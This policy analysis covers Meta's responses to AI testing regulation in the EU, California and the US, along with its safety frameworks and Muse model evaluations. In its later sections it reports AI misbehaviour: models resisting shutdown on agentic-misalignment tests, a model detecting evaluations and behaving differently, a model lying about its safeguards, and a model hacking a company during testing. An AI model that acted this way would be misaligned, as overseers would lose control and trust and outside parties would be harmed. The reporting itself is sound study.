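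The code's text gives some support to the claim about legal uncertainty. A company can follow the code completely and still break the law, because the drafters state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Official technical standards, once they exist, will give companies a formal presumption of compliance. Many of the code's promises depend on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "acceptable". Signatories must often meet the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A lawyer could reasonably worry about promising that when methods change every few months.

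The Commission published the code on 10 July and its guidelines on 18 July, the day of Kaplan's announcement. The guidelines clarified several points that would have mattered to Meta, including who is responsible for an altered model, but companies had only two weeks to study them before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

However, most of this uncertainty comes from the Act, so Meta could not avoid it by refusing to sign. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks without specifying how many tests are enough. The code gives some numbers, such as 20 business days for an evaluation and five for sending in a framework. A company that doesn't sign has to work out its own method and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough. Signing therefore looks safer for a company worried mainly about uncertainty.

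Kaplan's other claim is partly right too. The Act leaves open the choice between internal and external testing, while the code makes external evaluation the norm and requires companies to justify omitting it. The code also asks companies to forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk and to describe how they plan to develop a model over the following six months, neither of which Article 55 mentions. A company might well hesitate to give a regulator its plans for unreleased models, even in confidence.

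Meta's claim that these measures go "far beyond the scope" of the Act is more doubtful. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad enough to cover most of them, and the Act's preamble mentions external testing. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who led the drafting described the chapter as "a way of complying" with the duties for the most advanced models, and said they had faced "challenging legal constraints". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise described the code as operational guidance for meeting the Act's requirements. A voluntary guide can recommend more than the law's minimum without extending the law. Meta's complaint would be stronger if the Commission treated the code as compulsory in practice, and the guidelines do so to some extent.

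Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. The passages quoted by Bloomberg Law, The Decoder and Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, mention neither external evaluation nor copyright. Kroet added that Meta had earlier criticised the Commission's work on general-purpose AI for stifling innovation, but did not identify the measures Meta objected to.

Copyright is at least a plausible alternative explanation for Meta's refusal. The Act's copyright duties apply to every general-purpose model, regardless of size or openness, and AI developers have fought expensive lawsuits over their training material. However, the guidelines let a company opt out of individual chapters and lose the code's benefits only for the subjects those chapters cover. Meta could have signed the safety chapter and refused the copyright chapter, or the reverse, but it rejected the whole code. Its refusal is therefore good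 evidence that it opposed the European approach in general, but weak evidence that it objected to external evaluation in particular.

### What refusal changed

Because Meta refused to sign the code, it did not have to look for external evaluators before each release, keep to the code's timetable for reports, or give outside researchers free access to a version of the model with few safeguards. It could test its models itself and argue that this satisfied Article 55.

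Meta still had to evaluate its most powerful models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and notify the European Commission of any model above the threshold. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code and explains why the differences don't matter. The code is therefore likely to influence how the AI Office judges Meta, even though Meta rejected it.

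Suppose Meta trains a new model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe after six weeks of internal testing. If Meta had signed the code, the AI Office would check whether it had brought in external evaluators or qualified for an exception. Because it has not signed, Meta can argue that its own team was expert enough and that outsiders would have found nothing new. The AI Office may accept that argument, or it may ask for the test records and then for access to the model to run its own evaluation.

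The guidelines warn that companies outside the code may face more such requests, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. If Meta refused the code to avoid external evaluation, it gave up the chance to choose its own evaluators and made a government evaluation more likely. Refusing could still make sense for Meta, because the code's promise of external evaluation applied to nearly every major release, while the AI Office might never ask for one.

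Signatories also get some leniency. The Commission may reduce a signatory's fine if the company has kept its commitments under the code, and it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep them. It also promised to take into account that external evaluation was a young field with inconsistent methods. This promise partly addresses the complaint about missing standards that Rob Sherman had made in California.

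None of this had immediate consequences, because the Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including the Llama models Meta had released there by then, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extension does not cover Meta's later Muse models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the summer of 2025, a group of European AI companies that included the French developer Mistral asked for a two-year delay to the Act, and the Commission declined, The Decoder reported. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, and enforcement of the rules for those models began on schedule.

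The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing to provide information. At the rate of its third quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue would be about $258 billion a year, making its maximum fine about $7.7 billion. SB 1047's fines depended on the cost of training the model and would have been far smaller.

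Stan also reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission's guidelines support that reading. In them, it expects requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which it considers to begin when the main training run starts. But the power is discretionary, and a developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to test its model, or even read the developer's report, before launching.

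The Commission is still deciding how it will use these powers. Under draft rules from October 2026, it would normally have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A company that released a poorly tested model could therefore be fined long after replacing it. This gives developers a reason to keep good records, but it would not stop the release of a model whose dangers become clear within weeks.

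Meta's clearest recent clash with the Commission over AI concerns competition. Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and then let them back for a fee. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms, including free service messages, for up to three years while an investigation continues. The order does not concern testing under the AI Act, but Meta's treatment of rival assistants is in some tension with its argument for open models, which Zuckerberg based partly on the danger of depending on a platform whose owner can change the terms.

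### What Meta has kept from Europe

Meta began withholding models from Europe before the code existed. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its multimodal models there, and the licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 later barred organisations based in the EU from downloading and adapting those models.

The restriction takes the models away from European developers, but it does not clearly relieve Meta of its legal duties. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid responsibility for a model in Europe if it clearly excludes the whole EU market, including products that other companies build with the model and sell there. The company that brings such a product to Europe then becomes responsible for the model. But the Llama licence lets Europeans use products that contain the restricted models. If an American company put Llama 4 into an app and sold the app in Germany, Meta might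 still count as the model's provider.

Meta has the same difficulty with its own products. If it offers an assistant built on one of its models in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market, regardless of the licence for its weights. To stay outside the Act entirely, Meta would have to keep its best models out of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in Europe, at a considerable commercial cost.

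By September 2026 Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish its weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The article added that the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open and kept the stronger Muse Wonder on its own servers. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) argued that the exemption rewards this split.

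That is true only if the open model has no systemic risk, which is far from certain. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, meaning that the model uses only that many for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, the main training run would pass the Act's threshold if it used about 40 trillion tokens:

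6 × (42 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

That is about two and a half times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The total also includes later training and the computing used to generate private training data. Even below the threshold, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities. If the exemption does apply, Meta avoids only some documentation and the appointment of a representative, which seems a small benefit for giving away a model of this size.

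On 7 December, Meta announced in *Meet Muse* (2026) that its newest consumer product, a personal AI agent that can book a ski weekend or search a user's saved videos for clothes, was available in the EU. The agent had launched first in the United States and Canada (Vegvari, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*). If it runs on one of Meta's Muse models, as its name suggests, that model is now on the EU market and is not covered by the grace period that lasts until 2027. If the model also has systemic risk, Meta must be able to show the AI Office how it evaluated the model, and it cannot rely on the code to do so.

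## Meta's political spending in California and SB 53, 2025 and 2026

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the original. Scott Wiener based the new bill on the recommendations of experts Newsom had appointed after the veto, and its requirements for developers were much lighter. Meta still lobbied against it. In the summer of 2025, the company also set up a political committee to help elect Californians who favoured light regulation of AI.

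### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company determines whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack, what safeguards it would then apply, and how it uses outsiders to assess the risk.

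By the time the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't legally claim an evaluation that never took place.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and these can include some test results. *What They Are Saying*, a press release that Senator Scott Wiener's office issued while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, gives an example. A developer discovers during routine testing that its model has lied about how well its safeguards against bioweapons requests are working, and must report the lie if it materially increases the risk of catastrophic harm. However, a company that tests less will find less to report.

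Wiener's office compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, under which companies send their safety plans privately to a regulator. SB 53's disclosures are less detailed but public. The law also protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Meta earned about every two and a half minutes in 2025.

SB 53 does not require developers to let outsiders test their models. A company that used no external evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none, unless its own framework promised them. Officials cannot delay a release to wait for better evidence.

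The July 2025 draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Legislators removed that clause in September, shortly before the final votes. The state therefore depends heavily on whistleblowers to learn when a company has broken its own rules.

Meta easily meets the revenue test, but the law may not cover its best open-weight model. By the same rule of thumb as for Llama 3.1, Muse Spark Open would reach the computing threshold only after a main training run of about 400 trillion tokens:

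10^26 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4.0 × 10^14 tokens

That is more than 25 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The threshold also counts later training, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but SB 53 is more likely to apply to the stronger models that Meta keeps on its own servers.

### Why Meta opposed a weaker bill

Most of what Rob Sherman wrote about SB 1047 does not apply to SB 53. The new law has no shutdown duty and does not require developers to assess what others might do to their models after release. According to Wiener's office, it creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. It also does not hold developers to tests that do not yet exist, because each company describes its own tests. Wiener's office said that the bill wrote into law voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

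Meta nevertheless lobbied against the bill earlier in 2025, according to TechBriefly's *Meta launches super PAC to back pro AI candidates* (2025). That article appeared in August, when the bill still contained the audit clause, so Meta may have been opposing a stricter version than the one Newsom signed. After the signing, a Meta spokesperson called SB 53 a positive step towards balanced regulation. The amendments may have persuaded Meta to support the law, or it may have seen no point in opposing a law it could no longer stop.

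Open weights explain little of this opposition. An annual check of a company's records and the publication of a safety framework each cost about the same whether the company hosts its models or releases their weights. Sherman's complaint about a patchwork of state rules still applied, as did companies' usual dislike of disclosure and fines.

### A committee with one donor

Meta announced its committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (Meta California), in late August 2025, a few weeks before the legislature passed SB 53. Its principal officers are Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, both Meta vice-presidents for public policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. Rice said that Sacramento's approach to regulation "could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and endanger California's lead in technology. The committee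 would support candidates of either party who shared this view.

The committee is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. In California, an individual can give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*), but a super PAC can spend a million dollars on advertisements praising the same candidate.

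Super PACs that represent an industry usually have several donors. Leading the Future, which launched at the same time with $100 million, had backing from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and others. Its leaders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $10 million against one Senate candidate in California, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Donors to such a group have to agree on its goals. OpenAI and Perplexity may both dislike a state testing law, but they have no reason to pay for a campaign that helps Facebook.

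Meta can run its super PAC, Meta California, without anyone else's agreement. *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* (Nguyen, 2025) stressed that Meta could use it to run advertisements for its own interests alone. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* reported that the committee would favour candidates who wanted AI progress and American leadership in technology, and who would let parents decide on their children's online safety. The reported platform includes no position on testing models before release.

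Meta transferred $20 million to its committee, Meta California, in July 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), which republished an analysis by the non-profit news organisation CalMatters. The company spent nearly $30 million on California politics that year, including a little over $25 million given to 44 political committees. Almost all of the money given to committees went to Meta California and California Leads, a joint committee to which Meta and Google each gave $5 million.

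Meta also spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials, its highest total since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million, Anthropic a little over $200,000 and OpenAI about $155,000. Separately, Meta made 34 donations totaling $1.2 million to non-profits at the request of California politicians, including Newsom. Newsom's spokesperson said such donations did not influence the governor's decisions.

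These sums are large by Sacramento standards but a tiny share of Meta's revenue that year, which was $201 billion, or roughly $30 million every 80 minutes. Meta could afford to spend this much on a fairly minor concern, so the amount is weak evidence of how much a testing law worries the company.

### Preemption and the other states

If Congress overrode state AI laws, Meta would not need to influence each state legislature separately. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

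Federal preemption could replace fifty sets of state testing rules with one, which would answer Sherman's complaint about fragmentation. It could also block state rules without creating a federal testing duty, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. A company that objected only to inconsistent rules would have had little reason to prefer the moratorium to a common standard. Meta's support for it suggests that the company also wanted fewer rules, though Meta could reply that the states were moving quickly and Congress needed time to write a good law.

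After the Senate rejected the moratorium, state elections mattered more to AI companies. That autumn, Meta founded a second super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, to oppose state AI bills it considered too burdensome. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into its two super PACs, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). If the first, Meta California, still had only its original $20 million, the second had received $45 million.

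Meta had also reported spending $13.7 million on federal lobbying by late August 2025, about $8 million of it in the first quarter, according to OpenSecrets figures in Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC*. That total covers every subject the company lobbies on, so it doesn't show how much Meta spent on preemption.

### The 2026 elections

California's primary on 2 June put candidates of all parties on one ballot, and the two with the most votes advanced to the November election. In a strongly Democratic district, the primary often decides the seat, because a Democrat who advances usually beats a Republican easily in November. A few million dollars can make a large difference there, since many voters know little about the Democratic candidates.

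The most striking example was Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties. Ada Briceño, a union leader and former hotel worker, had the state Democratic Party's endorsement and led in internal polls. Between 9 April and the primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Mark Pulido, a more moderate Democrat, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Most of this money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Pulido eliminated Briceño and won the seat in November. Briceño said the money had "absolutely" decided the race.

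Meta supplied only a small part of the outside spending behind that defeat. Crystal Zermeño of the campaign group California Common Good wrote in a CalMatters opinion article, *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California's Legislature* (2026), that outside spending came to $10 million and that about 98 per cent of it went towards electing Pulido. California Leads spent $1.2 million of that, so Meta's share was about $600,000 if it and Google split the cost equally. Grow California, which Larsen and the investor Tim Draper founded, spent $4.1 million. Briceño might well have lost even without Meta's money.

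KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, judged that most of Silicon Valley's preferred candidates fell short in California's June primary. Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, won less than 4 per cent of the vote for governor despite $21 million of outside support. But 11 of the 12 legislative candidates whom California Leads and Grow California supported advanced to November, according to Firstenberg's *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, a report for the Phoenix Project, which opposes the influence of wealthy donors. Money evidently had more effect in small races, where there was less competing spending and less publicity.

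California Leads spent $17 million on the 2026 legislative races and Grow California spent $24 million. Together they accounted for 30 per cent of independent spending on those races, Wolffe (2026) reported in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*. At least nine Democrats with business support won seats. Wolffe names Annalisa Perea of Fresno as a winner helped by a Meta-funded committee.

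California Leads also backed three Republicans who lost, including a sitting state senator, Tony Strickland, according to Wolffe's *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (2026). Nathan Click, a strategist for the committee, would not discuss those defeats but said it would be active again in 2028.

KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* cites political analysts who said that tech-funded groups had mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe seats. Those Democrats were likely to win in November with or without the donations, so their victories are weak evidence that the money made a difference. The primaries are a better test, and they give some support to the claim that the spending worked. But the groups used detailed polling to choose their candidates, and may have chosen people who were already likely to do well.

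### What the voters heard

Firstenberg writes that California Leads and Grow California "took pains to avoid mentioning the tech industry, especially artificial intelligence". California Leads spent $1.66 million on the race of Andrae Gonzales, a Bakersfield city councilman. Its advertisements for him featured a union electrician and other working people. Gonzales campaigned on housing, education and the cost of living, and Pulido and David Penaloza campaigned on similar themes. Two opponents of the tech-funded candidates, Briceño and Jessie Lopez, had called for AI regulation.

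Firstenberg is a hostile source and describes the joint committee, not Meta California. But the account is plausible, because campaign consultants choose subjects that win votes, and praising AI companies would not have been popular in 2026. California law also requires these advertisements to name the committee's largest donors, so attentive viewers could find out who had paid.

None of the advertising that Firstenberg describes was about whether the state should require companies to test AI models before release, so the election results do not measure public opinion on that question. Somebody who voted for Pulido because of housing costs, for example, was not expressing a view on AI. The results also do not show that the winners oppose testing, and Pulido may turn out to support a bill that Meta dislikes.

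State records give another reason to doubt that Meta's political spending was a campaign about AI. California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, reports that Meta California gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing (FPPC, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the campaign $500,000. A company might donate because its staff can't afford homes nearby, or because it wants goodwill from the politicians and builders who support the measure.

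The commission also lists Meta as a leading donor to the California Medical Association's election committee, which gave money to a group supporting Penaloza. California Leads also gave that group $100,000. A voter who saw the group's advertisements would have had to trace its funding through two committees to find Meta's donation to the medical association's committee.

### Meta's other business in Sacramento

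Meta had other worries in California besides a law on catastrophic risk. Legislators considered more than 50 AI bills in 2025, most of which had nothing to do with testing frontier models. Johnson and Kimelman reported that by the summer of 2026, technology companies were also trying to shape half a dozen bills on data centres. Meta needs data centres whether or not it releases its models' weights.

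Bills to protect children probably mattered at least as much. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law requiring social media companies to show young users health warnings, and vetoed a bill that would have restricted the chatbots companies could offer to children. Both measures concerned products Meta already offered. He also signed a law requiring app stores and operating systems to give apps each user's age group. Meta supported that approach, which puts much of the work on Apple and Google and fits the promise in Meta California's platform to let parents take charge.

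In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming young people through addictive design, in the first of nearly 2,000 expected cases. Adu's *Paying for Power* reports that a New Mexico court had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before. The campaign group Issue One linked the industry's political spending to these defeats in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*. That link doesn't fit Meta very well, because the company had put its $65 million into the two super PACs before either verdict. But Meta already knew the lawsuits were coming, so they may still have influenced its plans.

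Meta presented its California committee as a response to AI regulation, and there is no reason to think it was lying. But legislators sympathetic to Meta on AI will often be sympathetic on privacy, data centres and social media too. Meta didn't have to decide which of these issues it was paying for, and outsiders can't tell from the spending totals.

### Ordinary lobbying or something worse?

Meta told CalMatters that its money would help elect candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". Others in the industry argue that technology companies are advocating for themselves like any interest group, and the spending figures partly support this. Oil and gas companies spent almost $34 million on lobbying the state in 2025, far more than Meta did. The California Teachers Association spent $60.5 million on a single ballot measure in 2026, three times what Meta had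 given Meta California.

Unions were sometimes able to match the other side's money. The two sides were fairly even in Assembly District 68, unlike in District 67. A union-funded committee raised nearly $2.5 million for Lopez, while the employers' group supporting Penaloza raised a little over $1.1 million. Spending by California Leads and Grow California brought the total on Penaloza's side to roughly $3 million.

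Critics are more concerned about how the money affects legislators than about the total. Jeremy Mack, the Phoenix Project's director, told CalMatters that companies find it cheaper to "buy out the politicians" than to oppose them once they are in office. Catherine Bracy, founder of TechEquity, a non-profit that supports AI regulation, said legislators notice a large fund even when nobody has used it against them, and worry about the next election. On this view, Meta's $20 million could have influenced votes in Sacramento before the committee bought any advertisements.

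Bracy's argument is plausible but hard to test, because legislators rarely admit to fearing a donor. SB 53 offers a rough check. Lawmakers knew about Meta's committee when they voted in September 2025, and they still passed the bill with support from both parties. They had dropped the annual audit a few days earlier, but Meta's committee may not have been the reason. Many other companies were also lobbying on the bill, and Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed its predecessor.

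## Meta's safety framework and voluntary federal testing, 2023 to August 2026

While Meta opposed California's testing bills and refused to sign the European code, it made voluntary promises about testing and published long accounts of its own tests. SB 53 has since made some of those promises legally binding.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

On 21 July 2023, Meta and six other American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release, as Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) reported. They promised to test their models, partly with independent experts. The promises covered only future models more powerful than any then available, so they did not apply to Llama 2, which Meta had released three days earlier.

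At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other developers went further. They each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies.

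### What the framework covers

The 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would use threat modelling and evaluations to decide who could access a model and whether to develop it further, according to a summary in AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). But the rules applied only to models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so they would not have covered a Llama model that only matched its best rivals.

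Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that document on 7 April 2026 and applies to more models. It covers any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas, and any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in both Californian bills. It adds a third risk area, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta describes nuclear weapons and AI-controlled machinery as emerging concerns and sets no limits for them yet. Although Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, the framework leaves out the harmful manipulation of large groups, one of the four risks that signatories of the European code must always assess.

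For each risk area, Meta names the outcomes it wants to prevent and how they might happen. In one scenario, a small group with modest skills learns to do complex biological work. In another, a model behaves well in tests but differently after release.

Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if people could not already bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". This excludes other companies' models from the comparison, much as SB 1047 did, and makes it harder to argue that a release is harmless because a rival's model is just as dangerous. But elsewhere in the framework, Meta compares each new model with similar ones from other developers and lets the comparison group in human studies use existing AI models, so it could cite the framework to defend either baseline.

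### Lower triggers and softer instructions

Meta rates each model "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical" according to the risk it would pose without safeguards. In 2025 the instruction for a critical model was "Stop", and for a high one "Do not release". In 2026 the instruction for a critical model is "Develop with mitigations", and for a high one "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now release a model rated at any level, provided it has shown that its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

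Meta also made the higher ratings easier to reach, so this may be less of a retreat than it looks. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning it would be essential to one. Now the test is whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning it would be a material factor. Suppose a model gives a terrorist group good laboratory advice that the group could also have bought from a corrupt scientist. The model is not essential, so it might have passed the old test, but its help is material, so it should fail the new one. Meta's rules still forbid releasing a model whose risk the company cannot reduce.

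The rules on hacking are the most precise. Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not have to test further. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the model high and delays its release until it has run harder tests. The high rating stands if, for example, the model takes over a realistic corporate network without setting off standard alarms, or writes a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. An outsider with the results could check whether Meta had followed these rules.

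Meta gives no comparable score at which a model becomes high-risk in biology, but it does give an example of how good the safeguards must be. On BioTIER, a set of biosecurity requests, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use common tricks to get round its refusals. The 40 per cent threshold is low, since a determined user can try another trick.

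### Who decides, and what outsiders may do

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, decide the rating. A release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Employees can report breaches of the framework in confidence, but their reports go to the same two executives and an internal governance team. No outsider has a vote, which isn't unusual, since OpenAI also made its decision on gpt-oss internally.

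Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate", a phrase used throughout the framework. They may help to imagine attacks, design tests or try to break the safeguards. Meta does not promise that outsiders will test every model, or that testers will get a minimum amount of time or access. It does promise to report what access it gave them. The vague wording protects Meta under SB 53, because California would find it hard to prove that the company had failed to consult outsiders when appropriate.

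Meta now promises that when it is considering releasing a model's weights, it will first train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate what an attacker could train it to do. This addresses a criticism of Meta's earlier practice. OpenAI did such training for gpt-oss in 2025, but Meta chose not to for Code World Model.

### What Meta published about its Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is more than 150 pages long, although SB 53 requires only a summary. Meta rated the model high in the area of chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would materially help someone make them. With safeguards, the model refused 98 per cent of the BioTIER requests. On the same test, run by Meta, GPT-5.4 refused 75.4 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2 per cent, so neither would have met Meta's example minimum.

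Meta also published less favourable results from a broader test of forbidden requests. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Muse Spark also came close to Meta's own limit on a test of agentic misalignment, which measures how often a model working by itself acts against its users' interests, for instance to avoid being shut down. It scored 47.7 per cent, and the framework gives 50 per cent as an example of the highest acceptable score. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta finished the new framework on 7 April, and the next day Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced both the framework and the Muse Spark report. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta chose the limit before or after it knew the score. The next version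 of the model scored 1.1 per cent.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) followed on 3 June and covered a version of the model that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Meta kept the same ratings and safeguards.

Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released on 9 July, was a harder case because it was much better at hacking. With ten attempts at each challenge, it solved 97 per cent of Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, up from 79 per cent for the first version. That triggered the harder tests, which gave mixed results. When Meta gave the model known software flaws and two hours to turn each into a working attack, it succeeded on 5 of 869 tasks, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta decided it still could not rule out a high rating and adopted one as a precaution.

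The security firm Irregular tested the same model with Meta and published its own account in *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model's predecessor had completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. Muse Spark 1.1 completed one, but it often lost track of the attack between stages. Irregular concluded that the model did not "materially alter the cyber threat landscape". Meta's own rating was therefore more cautious than Irregular's conclusion. That counts in favour of Meta's process, although caution required fairly little of Meta here, since it could add safeguards on its servers and release the model anyway.

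Apollo Research's work on the first Muse Spark shows more clearly what outside evaluators can add. Apollo found that the model detected it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Meta then found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. Meta put the finding in the report's abstract.

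In other cases, outsiders only designed the test. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes PropensityBench, which university researchers developed with Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in 2025. Meta's scientists ran it on Muse Spark before the model's release. A well-designed outside test makes it harder for a company to choose easy questions, but the company still controls how it runs the test and which results it publishes.

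Testing can also go wrong before anyone decides on a release. On 5 August, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Four months earlier, Meta had listed failure to contain an AI system among the emerging dangers it had no mature tests for.

### Federal testing without Meta

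In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to federal testing. CAISI's predecessor planned to give both companies feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models", according to a trade article that longform.social reposted. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes an early result, an evaluation of o1 conducted jointly with the British institute. OpenAI released the model that December.

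Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's testing program in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. This access is more useful than a few days with the finished product, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release.

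Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier lab now took part in government testing. It counted five labs and left out Meta, which had published its tests of Muse Spark a month earlier. Some observers evidently did not consider Meta a frontier developer then.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order gave officials until 1 August to complete a framework for these reviews. It imposed no penalty on a company that declined.

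### The last holdout

Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that the administration had been emailing Meta to press it to submit its models, and that Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Meta had not confirmed what the emails said. Meta's spokesman, Francis Brennan, did not dispute that Meta had no agreement. He said the company was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon (Quartz, 2026). A Commerce Department spokesman confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements.

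Neither Meta nor CAISI appears to have announced a signature since then. If Meta did sign, the date and terms are not public, and neither is the name of any Muse model that CAISI tested. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta signed a separate White House accord on audits and internal controls that September.

Meta released the first Muse Spark and its Contemplating version before Brennan spoke, so CAISI cannot have tested either before release under a signed agreement. Muse Spark 1.1 came out 16 days after the Times story. Even if Meta had signed an agreement the next day, CAISI would have had only about two weeks to test the model before release. The European code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Meta could have shared the model informally. Still, the first Muse model with a high rating for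 hacking probably reached the public without a full federal test.

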